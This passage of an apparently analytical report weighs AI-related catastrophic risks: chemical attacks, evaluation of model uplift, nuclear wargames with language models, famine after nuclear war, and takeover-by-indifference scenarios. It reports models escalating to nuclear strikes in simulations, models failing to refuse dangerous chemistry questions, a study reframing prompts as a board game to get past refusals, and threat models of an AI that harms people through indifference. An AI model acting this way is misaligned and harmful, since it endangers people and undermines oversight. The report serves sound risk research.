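The cult's leaders had been trying for years to acquire the means of killing on a vast scale, but the two nerve agent attacks together killed 22 people. About 5.7 billion people were alive in 1995, and the Tokyo attack killed roughly one person for every 400 million the cult ultimately hoped would die. That comparison is a little unfair, because the attack's immediate purpose was to disrupt a police raid that the leaders expected, and they can't have thought it would end the world.

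Aum is the best available counterexample to the idea that intent, money and scientific training are enough to cause mass deaths. But it is a poor example of the worry that the 2022 experiment raised, because the cult already had a suitable molecule. The nerve agent it used in Tokyo had been known since the 1930s, and a computer that proposed thousands of others would not have given the cult what it lacked.

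Aum is only one case, though, so its failure to kill on the scale it wanted can't be used to estimate what share of similar groups would fail. The cult also had no AI system to consult. Someone who thinks AI will soon replace scarce expertise can accept the historical record and still expect the next such group to do better. But Aum was rich and determined, had its own chemists, and killed dozens of people at most in its chemical attacks, so anyone who forecasts millions of deaths has to assume an enormous increase in what such a group could do.

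States have more resources, and they account for most actual use of chemical weapons. Brackmann and colleagues mention the Syrian civil war and recent assassinations, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) notes that Dutch and German intelligence agencies accuse Russia of increasing its use of chemical weapons. The biological trials concentrated on whether AI can turn a novice into a weapon maker, which matters little for governments like these because they already employ chemists.

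### Harm that spreads by itself and harm that does not

Popular accounts often classify the 2022 experiment as biological. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a page published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, describes it under the heading "Bio-weapons". In September 2026, MIT Technology Review published the Japanese edition of an article prompted by Coxon's resignation, with a headline that put the 40,000 toxic molecules next to the words "the day AI creates biological weapons" (*AIが生物兵器を生む日*). The experiment's original authors encouraged this by using the term "biochemical weapons".

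The confusion matters because a toxic chemical, unlike a pathogen, does not reproduce. It may drift, linger or contaminate someone who touches a victim, but it thins out as it spreads, and the amount released limits how many people it can harm. Someone who wanted to harm a thousand times as many people would need to make and release far more of it.

An infection multiplies in each person who catches it. If every infected person infects two others, one case leads to a total of about 2,000 after ten rounds, 2 million after twenty and 2 billion after thirty. Real epidemics slow down well before that as people become immune, avoid one another or get treatment, and most infections never spread so steadily. Still, the size of an epidemic depends much more on how well the disease spreads than on how many people catch it at the start. With an infection, unlike a chemical, a small group could in principle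 start something far larger than itself.

Several of the world's most industrialised states used poison gas against one another for years during the First World War, and historians commonly put the deaths at about 90,000. As a rough comparison, the influenza of 1918, which nobody made or released on purpose, killed 200 times as many people, or some 18 million, even on a low estimate.

This is why people who worry about extinction usually talk about disease rather than chemicals. The least plausible step in the chemical route is the last one, from a successful attack to the death of everyone. However, some biological weapons, like chemicals, do not spread easily from person to person. A chemical attack could still kill thousands, though this is far below the 10 million deaths that some writers set as the threshold for a catastrophe.

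### What official bodies and developers have published

An OPCW working group on AI, with 15 members from 14 countries, met during 2025 and reported in March 2026. It found that AI is already changing chemistry in ways that matter to the treaty. Software can help chemists plan their work, and automated laboratories can do some of it with less human involvement. Both speed up legitimate research, but they could also reduce the time and expertise needed to make a harmful chemical. The group cites the 2022 experiment to illustrate that concern.

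The OPCW's advisers give no probability of an attack and say that they concentrated on developments relevant to the organisation's work "rather than on speculative or long-term technological possibilities". Eight of their sixteen recommendations are about the OPCW's own inspections, staff and use of AI, for example in processing the declarations that states submit. Others call for it to monitor automated laboratories and to make software companies more aware of the treaty. The advisers also want to use AI to anticipate new chemical threats, which would be a defensive use of the idea behind the 2022 experiment. They acknowledge that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

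The Global Challenges Foundation is more worried about the treaties themselves. It argues that slow diplomatic negotiation and national enforcement are poorly suited to fast, decentralised innovation. Even so, verification is stronger for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Inspectors under the chemical treaty had verified the destruction of more than 99% of declared stockpiles by 2022, whereas the biological treaty has no verification system.

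Tests of AI models, by contrast, focus mostly on biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, is an example. The developer ran a biology trial with human participants and found that its model gave no more help than a comparable model that anyone can download. For chemistry, it used a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and it cautions that a high score does not by itself show an ability to make weapons.

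Many developers use the same test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a version with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Amazon also commissions independent studies with human participants. To meet Amazon's high threshold, a model would have to enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

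Models have done well on chemistry questions for some time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a human expert score of 43.3%. Every model in the study beat it, and the best scored 79.4%. The same study found that most models failed to refuse dangerous chemical questions properly. The high scores may overstate the danger, because professional chemists can do chemistry even though they get fewer than half the answers right. The test must therefore be measuring something else, probably breadth of recall. The biological trials give another reason for caution, since novices with AI gained far more on written problems than in the laboratory.

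*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes standards for judging how much AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and reports a large study. It considers scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. The Tokyo attack caused many times that number, counting the injured, so a model could exceed this threshold without making a catastrophe with millions of casualties any more likely.

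*Mind the Chemical Gap*, an online commentary by osint4cbrne, explains that testers began with biology because a disease can spread by itself and kill more people, and that OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for a combined biological and chemical category. Anthropic's thresholds also combine the two, and its expert raters include only three chemists. The commentary objects that the two risks could grow at different rates, in which case a reassuring biological result would hide a growing chemical risk. It also says the OPCW has acknowledged this problem, but the summary and recommendations of the OPCW report contain no such criticism.

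The objection is sound whoever makes it, because chemistry and biology require different skills and materials, and a model could improve at one without improving equally at the other. How much the gap matters depends on the size of the harm. For an attack that kills hundreds or thousands, the published tests leave a good deal unknown, and a trial of practical chemistry with harmless substitutes would be worth running. Better tests would change the estimate for extinction much less, because poisons do not spread from person to person, and that would remain true even if a model made every user a competent chemist.

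## Nuclear war: simulated crises and human control of launch decisions

Anyone who wanted to kill millions of people with an engineered disease would first have to create it. Nuclear weapons already exist, and nine states own them, so analysts worry mainly that AI will change how governments decide whether to use them. (Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone, partly through the famine that might follow, is a separate question.)

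They describe several ways this could happen. If AI speeds up military operations, leaders may have less time to check a report or call the other side. Officials may accept a machine's wrong advice because its advice is usually right. An automated system could falsely report an attack. Finally, a nuclear-armed state deters attack partly by hiding some of its weapons, so that it could always strike back. Leaders who feared that an enemy's AI could find those weapons might feel pressure to use them before losing them, even if no AI could actually find them.

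These dangers make one another worse. For example, a false warning is most likely to go uncorrected when leaders have little time and trust the system that issued it.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions within a few years. They doubt that autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", will reach that threshold soon, because of their cost and limits on how many can be produced. They see much more potential for catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons.

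AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. Better verification should reduce false alarms. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Nobody has established whether the opportunities outweigh the risks.

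### The first wargames with language models

Researchers study how AI would behave in a nuclear crisis by simulating one. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt, though it is now mostly of historical interest. In each run, copies of one language model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

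All five models escalated at first, and none showed a clear overall trend towards de-escalation in any of the three situations. Some games turned violent suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted it. Nuclear strikes were rare for most models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered one, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in at most about 0.2% of their actions. But a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training ordered strikes in about 7% of its actions, and once justified one by saying "We have it! Let's use it."

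Developers replaced all these models long ago, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Rivera and colleagues also warned that the wording of their prompts had probably affected the results.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) later confirmed how much the wording of a prompt can matter. It reran the neutral scenario with a small model and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. When the addition told the model to think through ways to de-escalate before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57% and nuclear actions fell to zero. Nuclear actions were already rare, since the published average implies about six in ten whole games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. However, a similarly short addition could probably also make a model escalate more,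 and people who write prompts during a crisis may not choose wording that encourages restraint.

### Twenty-one games between newer models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London described a more elaborate experiment in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. (Developers have since released stronger models.) Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

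On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced their intended action. They then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement, without seeing the other side's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last for 40. To imitate the confusion of real crises, the game also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced by a more extreme one, and the opponent would not know that this was unintended.

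In 95% of the games (20 of 21), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than whole cities. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind aimed at an enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games but never began an all-out war.

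Eight of the 30 options involved making a concession, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after nuclear threats or strikes.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%.

Payne infers that the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons that has held since 1945, barely restrains the models. They seem to stop short only of total annihilation, whereas people have stopped short of any nuclear use. Payne also infers that safety training makes a model reluctant to escalate but doesn't rule escalation out, so a model that seems restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another.

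### What the rules rewarded

The first inference is the weaker one, because the game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. The most extreme threats counted in full only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. A side could win by launching an all-out attack alone, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn.

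Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. One told the players that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that never makes concessions under these rules may simply be playing to win. People playing strategy games also fire missiles that they would be horrified to fire in real life.

Payne reasonably replies that the three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. These differences support the second inference, that context matters, better than the first. Even for that inference, the games with deadlines also had different and often more frightening storylines, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

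A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave results that look almost opposite. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. About half of the scenarios described a crisis and asked the model which of five actions it would recommend to a real state. In these scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

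Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 choices across both players, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of such games would include at least one. That is about half of the 95%, and differences in rules and prompts probably explain much of the rest.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much changing a game's rules can change the result. Nine models each chose the final move of a game in which only their own side had nuclear weapons and the enemy could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the task as an academic board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93%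 of runs under every condition.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent. When its side was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%, though the strategic situation was the same.

GPT-5.2 appears in three of the studies, and its results differ enormously:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
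|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | a multiple-choice question about a crisis | under 2% of answers |
| Payne | a long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | a game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | one final move against an enemy that could not retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Each figure describes GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons under a particular prompt and set of rules, so it makes little sense to ask which one is its true willingness. A model that plays a president in a game is also not a launch system, and Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

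### Advice that reaches leaders

A model can influence the use of a weapon without controlling it, which is the best reason to take the simulations seriously. Elbaum and Panter report that American national security agencies already use language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. They give the example of a staff officer who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. A commander who then chooses among three options still makes the decision, but a model may have determined what those options were.

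Rivera and colleagues fear that busy officials would come to rely on such advice and carry it out with little thought, which would in effect leave the model in charge. Jensen and colleagues worry more about nuclear threats than about nuclear strikes. If the tools that staff use suggest threats in 10% or 20% of their answers, leaders may begin to see threats as routine.

AI advice can also be inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order, and on the crisis questions all five answers matched only 43% of the time. On 24% of the crisis questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency, and one who asked five times could choose the answer that supported a decision already made.

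But all these studies measured what models recommend when no human leader accepts or rejects the advice. Leaders might ignore a reckless suggestion, or it might make them more careful. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with the models'. They cite an earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. Researchers could test the effect of advice more directly by randomly assigning experienced officers to handle a simulated crisis with or without a model's advice and comparing the two groups' decisions, much as Active Site did with novices in the laboratory.

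### Promises to keep humans in control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such joint statement with the United States. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some form of similar statement. Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea had not.

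These are political statements. The one from Lima is not a treaty, defines no terms and provides for no inspections. It also covers only the last step, the decision to use the weapons. If an automated system wrongly reported an attack, a president with a few minutes to decide could believe it and order a launch. The statement would not prevent this, because a human would still have made the decision.

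Arms control specialists made related complaints in the autumn of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that states have begun to integrate AI into nuclear systems before the necessary safety frameworks exist, and urges every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind.

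Governments may also have a motive to give up some human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may hope that a human leader will be too afraid to carry out a threat, but fear would not stop a machine. Payne cites survey experiments by the same two researchers which suggest that automation can make a threat more believable for this reason. The drawback is that a machine that nobody can talk out of retaliating might also retaliate by mistake.

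The pledges are therefore modest evidence that governments will not soon let a machine make the final launch decision. Governments gave up little by making them, because few leaders would want to hand over that power. The pledges offer hardly any reassurance about faulty warnings, hurried decisions or misplaced trust, the dangers that analysts stress most.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He doubted that an American attack would begin with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He correctly reported a malfunction.

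Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but he had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors might have waited for confirmation from radar, or Soviet leaders might have refused to act on a report of five missiles. Nobody knows how likely they would have been to retaliate, and without that probability the incident can't be used to measure the risk of nuclear war.

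Suppose historians agreed on ten comparable incidents since 1945. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 1%. If each had a one in 100 chance, the overall chance was nearly 10%, and at one in ten it was 65%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is compatible with all three estimates, because even in the last case there was a 35% chance of avoiding one.

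Historians also disagree on the number of incidents. Governments keep many of them secret, some more than others. A broad definition would include every false alarm that an operator dismissed within a minute, which would lengthen the list but greatly reduce the average danger per incident. Multiplying the number of incidents on one list by the average danger of those on another would give a meaningless rate.

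One can ignore near misses and count only the years without nuclear war, but there have been only about 80. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the world would have had less than a 2% chance of avoiding it for that long, so a constant risk that high looks unlikely. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it would have been 45%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%. Eighty years is too short to distinguish reliably between these last two risks, although one is ten times the other.

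Payne suggests that the record may also have survivorship bias, because the crises we can study are those that ended without nuclear use. This objection is strongest for a war that would have left nobody to study it. Survivors of a smaller nuclear war would have recorded it, so the absence of one is real but weak evidence.

Even an exact historical rate would come from decades when people interpreted most of the warnings themselves, so it might not apply if AI did more of the interpreting. In 1983 a machine raised a false alarm and a person recognised it as false. That is a reason to keep people involved, although a less sceptical officer might have believed the alarm and a better machine might never have raised it.

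## Food supply: what past and modelled harvest failures show

Researchers have written far less about AI and harvests than about AI and disease or nuclear war. The section on biological and chemical weapons in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of evidence on AI risks, does not mention crops, livestock or food supply. Nor do the main findings of the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* noted that risk assessments often consider only high-consequence events such as pandemics. That remark was about the neglect of chemical weapons and toxins, but the same narrow focus may explain why farming gets so little attention.

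Writers who connect AI with food mostly worry about computer systems failing or being attacked. NC-CIPSeR's *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at Carleton University in Canada, urges the government to rehearse how essential food services would continue if digital systems failed. Norton and Sachs's trade magazine article *Malevolent, Misaligned, and Misused* (2026) tells food companies to treat AI as a security problem. SciTechDaily's *Researchers warn risks of using AI to grow our food are substantial* describes a hypothetical hacker interfering with a vast wheat field run entirely by algorithms, but gives no indication of how many people would go hungry.

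Governments take the threat of deliberate attacks on farming seriously. *Chairman Strong Leads Hearing Counter Agroterrorism Threats* (2026), a notice from US Representative Dale Strong's office, describes a February 2026 hearing where officials discussed border screening, coordination between agencies and training. *Agricultural Security Considerations for the U.S. Corn Belt* (Hoard, Williams and Luckey, 2026), written for RAND, reviews dangers to American maize farming, from plant disease and drought to changes in supply chains. Officials worried about such attacks long before chatbots existed, so their concern is weak evidence that AI has made an attack more likely. Anthropic's exercise with five biologists comes closer to measuring AI's effect, but it tested how well AI helped people protect a crop rather than attack one.

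Direct evidence is scarce, so the best guide is what happens when harvests fail for any reason. The most thoroughly modelled cause is nuclear war.

### From smoke to hunger

Nuclear explosions over cities would start enormous fires. If the soot rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air, it could spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail in countries that took no part in the war.

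In a 2022 paper in Nature Food, Lili Xia and colleagues used a chain of computer models to estimate the consequences. They began with six amounts of soot, each matched to an imagined week-long war. A climate model calculated how the soot would change sunlight, temperature and rainfall. A crop model then simulated harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat under those conditions, and a fisheries model simulated the catch at sea. The researchers assumed that other crops would do about as badly as those four and worked out how many calories each country would have.

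Five of the wars are between India and Pakistan. The sixth and largest is between Russia and the United States with its allies.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
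| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, calories from the main crops fell by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would be a bigger drop than any in the global records, which begin in 1961. In the largest war, they fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years, and farmland became almost 15°C colder at worst.

The estimates in the last column are based on the assumption that people eat all the stored food in the first year. After that, countries stop trading food, and each one gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as its own harvest can support and nothing to anyone else. People also eat half of the grain that farmers now feed to animals. Rationing this way keeps the number of deaths down, because sharing too little food equally could starve everybody. The estimates are therefore optimistic about rationing,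 though they are pessimistic in assuming that trade stops.

The pessimistic assumption about trade strongly affects these estimates. Xia and colleagues calculated that ending international food trade in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, would have left 5.2% of people, about 350 million, without enough to eat. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war they modelled, where people make up some of the lost food by eating animal feed. In that war, the loss of trade may well do more harm than the cold.

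The assumption matters in bigger wars too. If a war produced 47 million tonnes of soot, the world would still produce enough food for everyone, provided people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the globe. With the same harvest, the number who starve could be 2.5 billion or, in principle, zero, depending on whether those conditions are met. Xia and colleagues don't expect food to be shared so equally, noting that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when there was plenty of food.

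They also left out some things that would reduce deaths, such as switching to hardier crops, and others that would increase them, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. They used one model at each stage and simulated each war only once, except the smallest.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, describes the climate step as relatively well understood. The least understood steps come before it (how leaders would use the weapons and what would burn) and after it (how ecosystems and societies would respond). Because uncertainty builds up from step to step, the National Academies conclude that the outcome of a given war cannot yet be quantified precisely. Their largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 assumed for the five billion figure.

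According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists largely accept that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but they disagree about whether fires would carry that much so high. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to think they could, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories are more doubtful. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement. That possibility is a reason to check their work, but it doesn't show how high smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

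The estimate of five billion deaths assumes a very large war, fires that lift 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, an end to the food trade and little adaptation by farmers. The study gives no probability for any of these. Even if all of them came true, more than a billion people would still have food at the end of the second year, so the model does not show extinction.

### Ireland in the 1840s and the United States in 1970

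Real crop failures that destroyed the same amount of food have also killed very different numbers of people. A plant disease ruined much of Ireland's potato crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846, and struck badly again in 1848. Historians commonly estimate that about one million of Ireland's roughly 8.5 million people died, and at least another million emigrated.

In 1970 a different disease cut the American maize harvest by about 15%, or almost 700 million bushels. CPIF's *The next pandemic could strike crops, not people* reports that this destroyed more calories than were lost in the Irish famine. That is plausible, because the lost maize had enough calories to feed roughly 80 million people for a year, over nine times Ireland's population in 1845. The loss caused no famine, and the US agriculture department's Economic Research Service records that the price of maize rose 15%, from $1.16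 to $1.33 a bushel.

Americans ate little of that maize and fed most of it to animals. When grain becomes expensive, farmers can keep fewer animals, which the USDA compares to having a reserve of grain. The country also had government stocks and other crops, and could afford to buy food abroad. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) shows that normal or good yields in other parts of the maize belt made up for some of the losses.

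About three million people in Ireland had lived mainly on potatoes, and many had no money to buy anything else. Merchants kept exporting grain after the potatoes failed, although by 1847 the country was importing much more grain than it exported. Government policy both relieved and worsened the famine. In the summer of 1847, public soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. The government in London then closed them and left relief largely to local Irish taxpayers, and people continued to die for years. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, then the richest state in the world, which had the means to feed more people.

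The two cases differ in too many ways to tell how much of the contrast came from wealth and how much from trade or policy. The Irish crop also failed repeatedly, whereas American farmers had a good harvest in 1971, although TIME's *The Farm Plague* had warned early that year that the disease could destroy up to half the crop. Still, the comparison shows that lost calories do not lead to deaths at a fixed rate.

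A deliberate attack on crops, with or without AI, that did as much damage as the disease of 1970 would cost a rich country a lot of money and probably kill few people there. Poorer countries that rely on imported grain could suffer more from the higher prices. To kill even 10 million people, the minimum some writers set for a catastrophe, the loss would have to overwhelm trade, reserves and relief as well as the harvest. Neither case comes close to showing that an attack could do this.

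The 1970 harvest loss was under 2% of the world's grain, and other regions had food to sell. A worldwide loss of sunlight would be much harder to absorb. In the largest war Xia modelled, almost no region would have food to sell.

### Food that needs less sunlight

Some researchers think people could produce enough to eat even then. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) examines the same case of 150 million tonnes of soot, with and without trade. It allows for rationing, storing surplus food until the coldest years, and rapidly expanding "resilient foods", which depend less on today's climate. These include cold-tolerant crops, greenhouse vegetables, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from microbes that feed on methane, the main component of natural gas.

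Rivers and colleagues found that these foods, combined with continued trade, could feed the world's whole population. Xia and colleagues estimated that the same amount of soot would leave about 80% of people without food. The two results are compatible because Xia and colleagues deliberately left such foods out, but acknowledged that they could save lives if the production systems were already working.

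Rivers and colleagues used linear optimisation, which finds the best result possible within a set of limits. It can show that enough food could be produced, but not that governments would organise production in time or keep their borders open while their own citizens were hungry. In Ireland, a large part of the problem was getting food to people who couldn't pay for it.

Some of these food sources are already familiar, including greenhouse crops, seaweed, fishing and crops moved to warmer land. But nobody has had to expand them all at once, in the dark and cold, after a severe loss of staple crops. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a review by García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), puts that loss at up to about 90% in the worst year and calls for trials of rapid deployment. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, an article about the work of the nonprofit ALLFED,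 describes some continuing research as unfinished and "only a first data point", and recommends pilot field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions.

People would need enough vitamins and minerals as well as calories. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Asal, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) designed cheap diets for poor countries and found them short of calcium, iodine and vitamin B12. They propose fortifying food to correct this. Much of this research comes from a small group who advocate resilient foods, and David Denkenberger is a co-author of all three studies. Their results are a good reason to doubt that five billion deaths would be inevitable, but until someone runs the trials, they are weak evidence about how many people would survive.

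### One famine, several routes

Hunger could also follow a pandemic. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled the trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice, which supply about 60% of the world's calories. They considered a loss of sunlight and, separately, a widespread failure of infrastructure, which a severe solar storm or a pandemic could cause. Trade withstood small disruptions but not large ones, and in the sunlight scenario many countries lost 50% to 100% of their food imports.

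Famine is therefore often the last step of the nuclear route, and it could be a late step of the biological one. Estimates of deaths from nuclear war that leave out famine will be far too low. In the six wars Xia modelled, between 9 and 18 times as many people lack food after two years as die in the attacks.

Listing famine as a separate danger causes the opposite error, because it counts the same deaths twice. In the largest modelled war, about 5.7 billion people die, either directly or from hunger. Someone who entered that total under "nuclear war" and then entered the 5.3 billion hunger deaths again under "famine" would count 11 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive.

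Adding probabilities can double-count in the same way, though the mistake is harder to spot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to a catastrophic nuclear war and a 2.5% chance to a catastrophic famine, and believes that three-quarters of such wars would cause such a famine. Famines that follow a war then make up 1.5 percentage points of the 2.5%, and the 2% already includes those wars. Only the remaining percentage point adds to the total, so the chance of at least one of the two catastrophes is 3%, not 4.5%.

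A famine caused by AI belongs under agriculture alone only if it starts on the farm, through a deliberate attack on crops or a failure of the systems that manage them. This is also the kind of famine with the least published evidence. The billions of deaths in the nuclear studies result from a war, so they don't show how likely AI is to cause a famine without one.

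## Pollution: harm as a by-product of industry

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which most people starve, although no one planned to kill them. Robots become common in 2027, and from 2030 they take over almost all paid work. They also become the main customers, so serving them becomes more profitable than feeding people, and solar panels replace crops across the world. Toxic pollution, which does not hurt machines, gets worse in some regions.

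The argument for by-product harm on this scale needs an economy that grows fast enough to change the whole planet, machines that can tolerate conditions people can't, and a lack of concern for people in whoever or whatever runs the economy. Machines can obviously do without crops, drinking water and oxygen, so the dispute is about growth and concern. (Releasing greenhouse gases on purpose, which RAND has studied as a possible cause of extinction, is a different matter because somebody intends the damage.)

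### Soares and Christiano

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that he expected a very powerful AI to kill people if it were completely indifferent to them, though he did not mention pollution. He reasoned that the AI could use the energy in living things and the Sun, and that people who had built one superintelligence might build another that competed with it.

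Paul Christiano raised it in a comment below the post. "If you develop as fast as possible you will wreck the human habitat", he wrote, and he found this more plausible than Soares's example of an AI that encloses the Sun to collect its energy and leaves the Earth to freeze. Christiano was criticising Soares, not predicting extinction, and he went on to argue that an AI could avoid wrecking the habitat while giving up very little. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, not 99%.

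Soares replied that his post covered only an AI with no concern for people. He said he had not thought much about the separate question of whether a real AI would have a little concern for them.

### Companies in competition

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch described another route to the same result, in which no single AI takes over. In his story, companies start using software that does the work of managers, and those that hold back lose business. Soon, automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mostly with one another. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. Countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. By the time people agree that the firms endanger them, they depend on those firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland,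 drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, fixing or switching off one company's AI would leave its competitors heading in the same direction. He therefore wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as making each AI system safe.

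The story depends on firms quickly adopting whatever is most efficient. One admiring reader objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against them. Also, as long as people have money, a shortage of clean water makes it profitable to supply, and automated firms would compete to do so. People must therefore have lost most of their wealth and political power before the water runs out, as they have in Critch and Tsimerman's version. Critch would mainly have to show that this loss would happen, since pollution causes the deaths only afterward.

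### The arithmetic of waste heat

Heat is the one pollutant that no technology can eliminate, because nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that one way an indifferent AI could kill everyone is by building power plants and computers until the planet is too hot for people.

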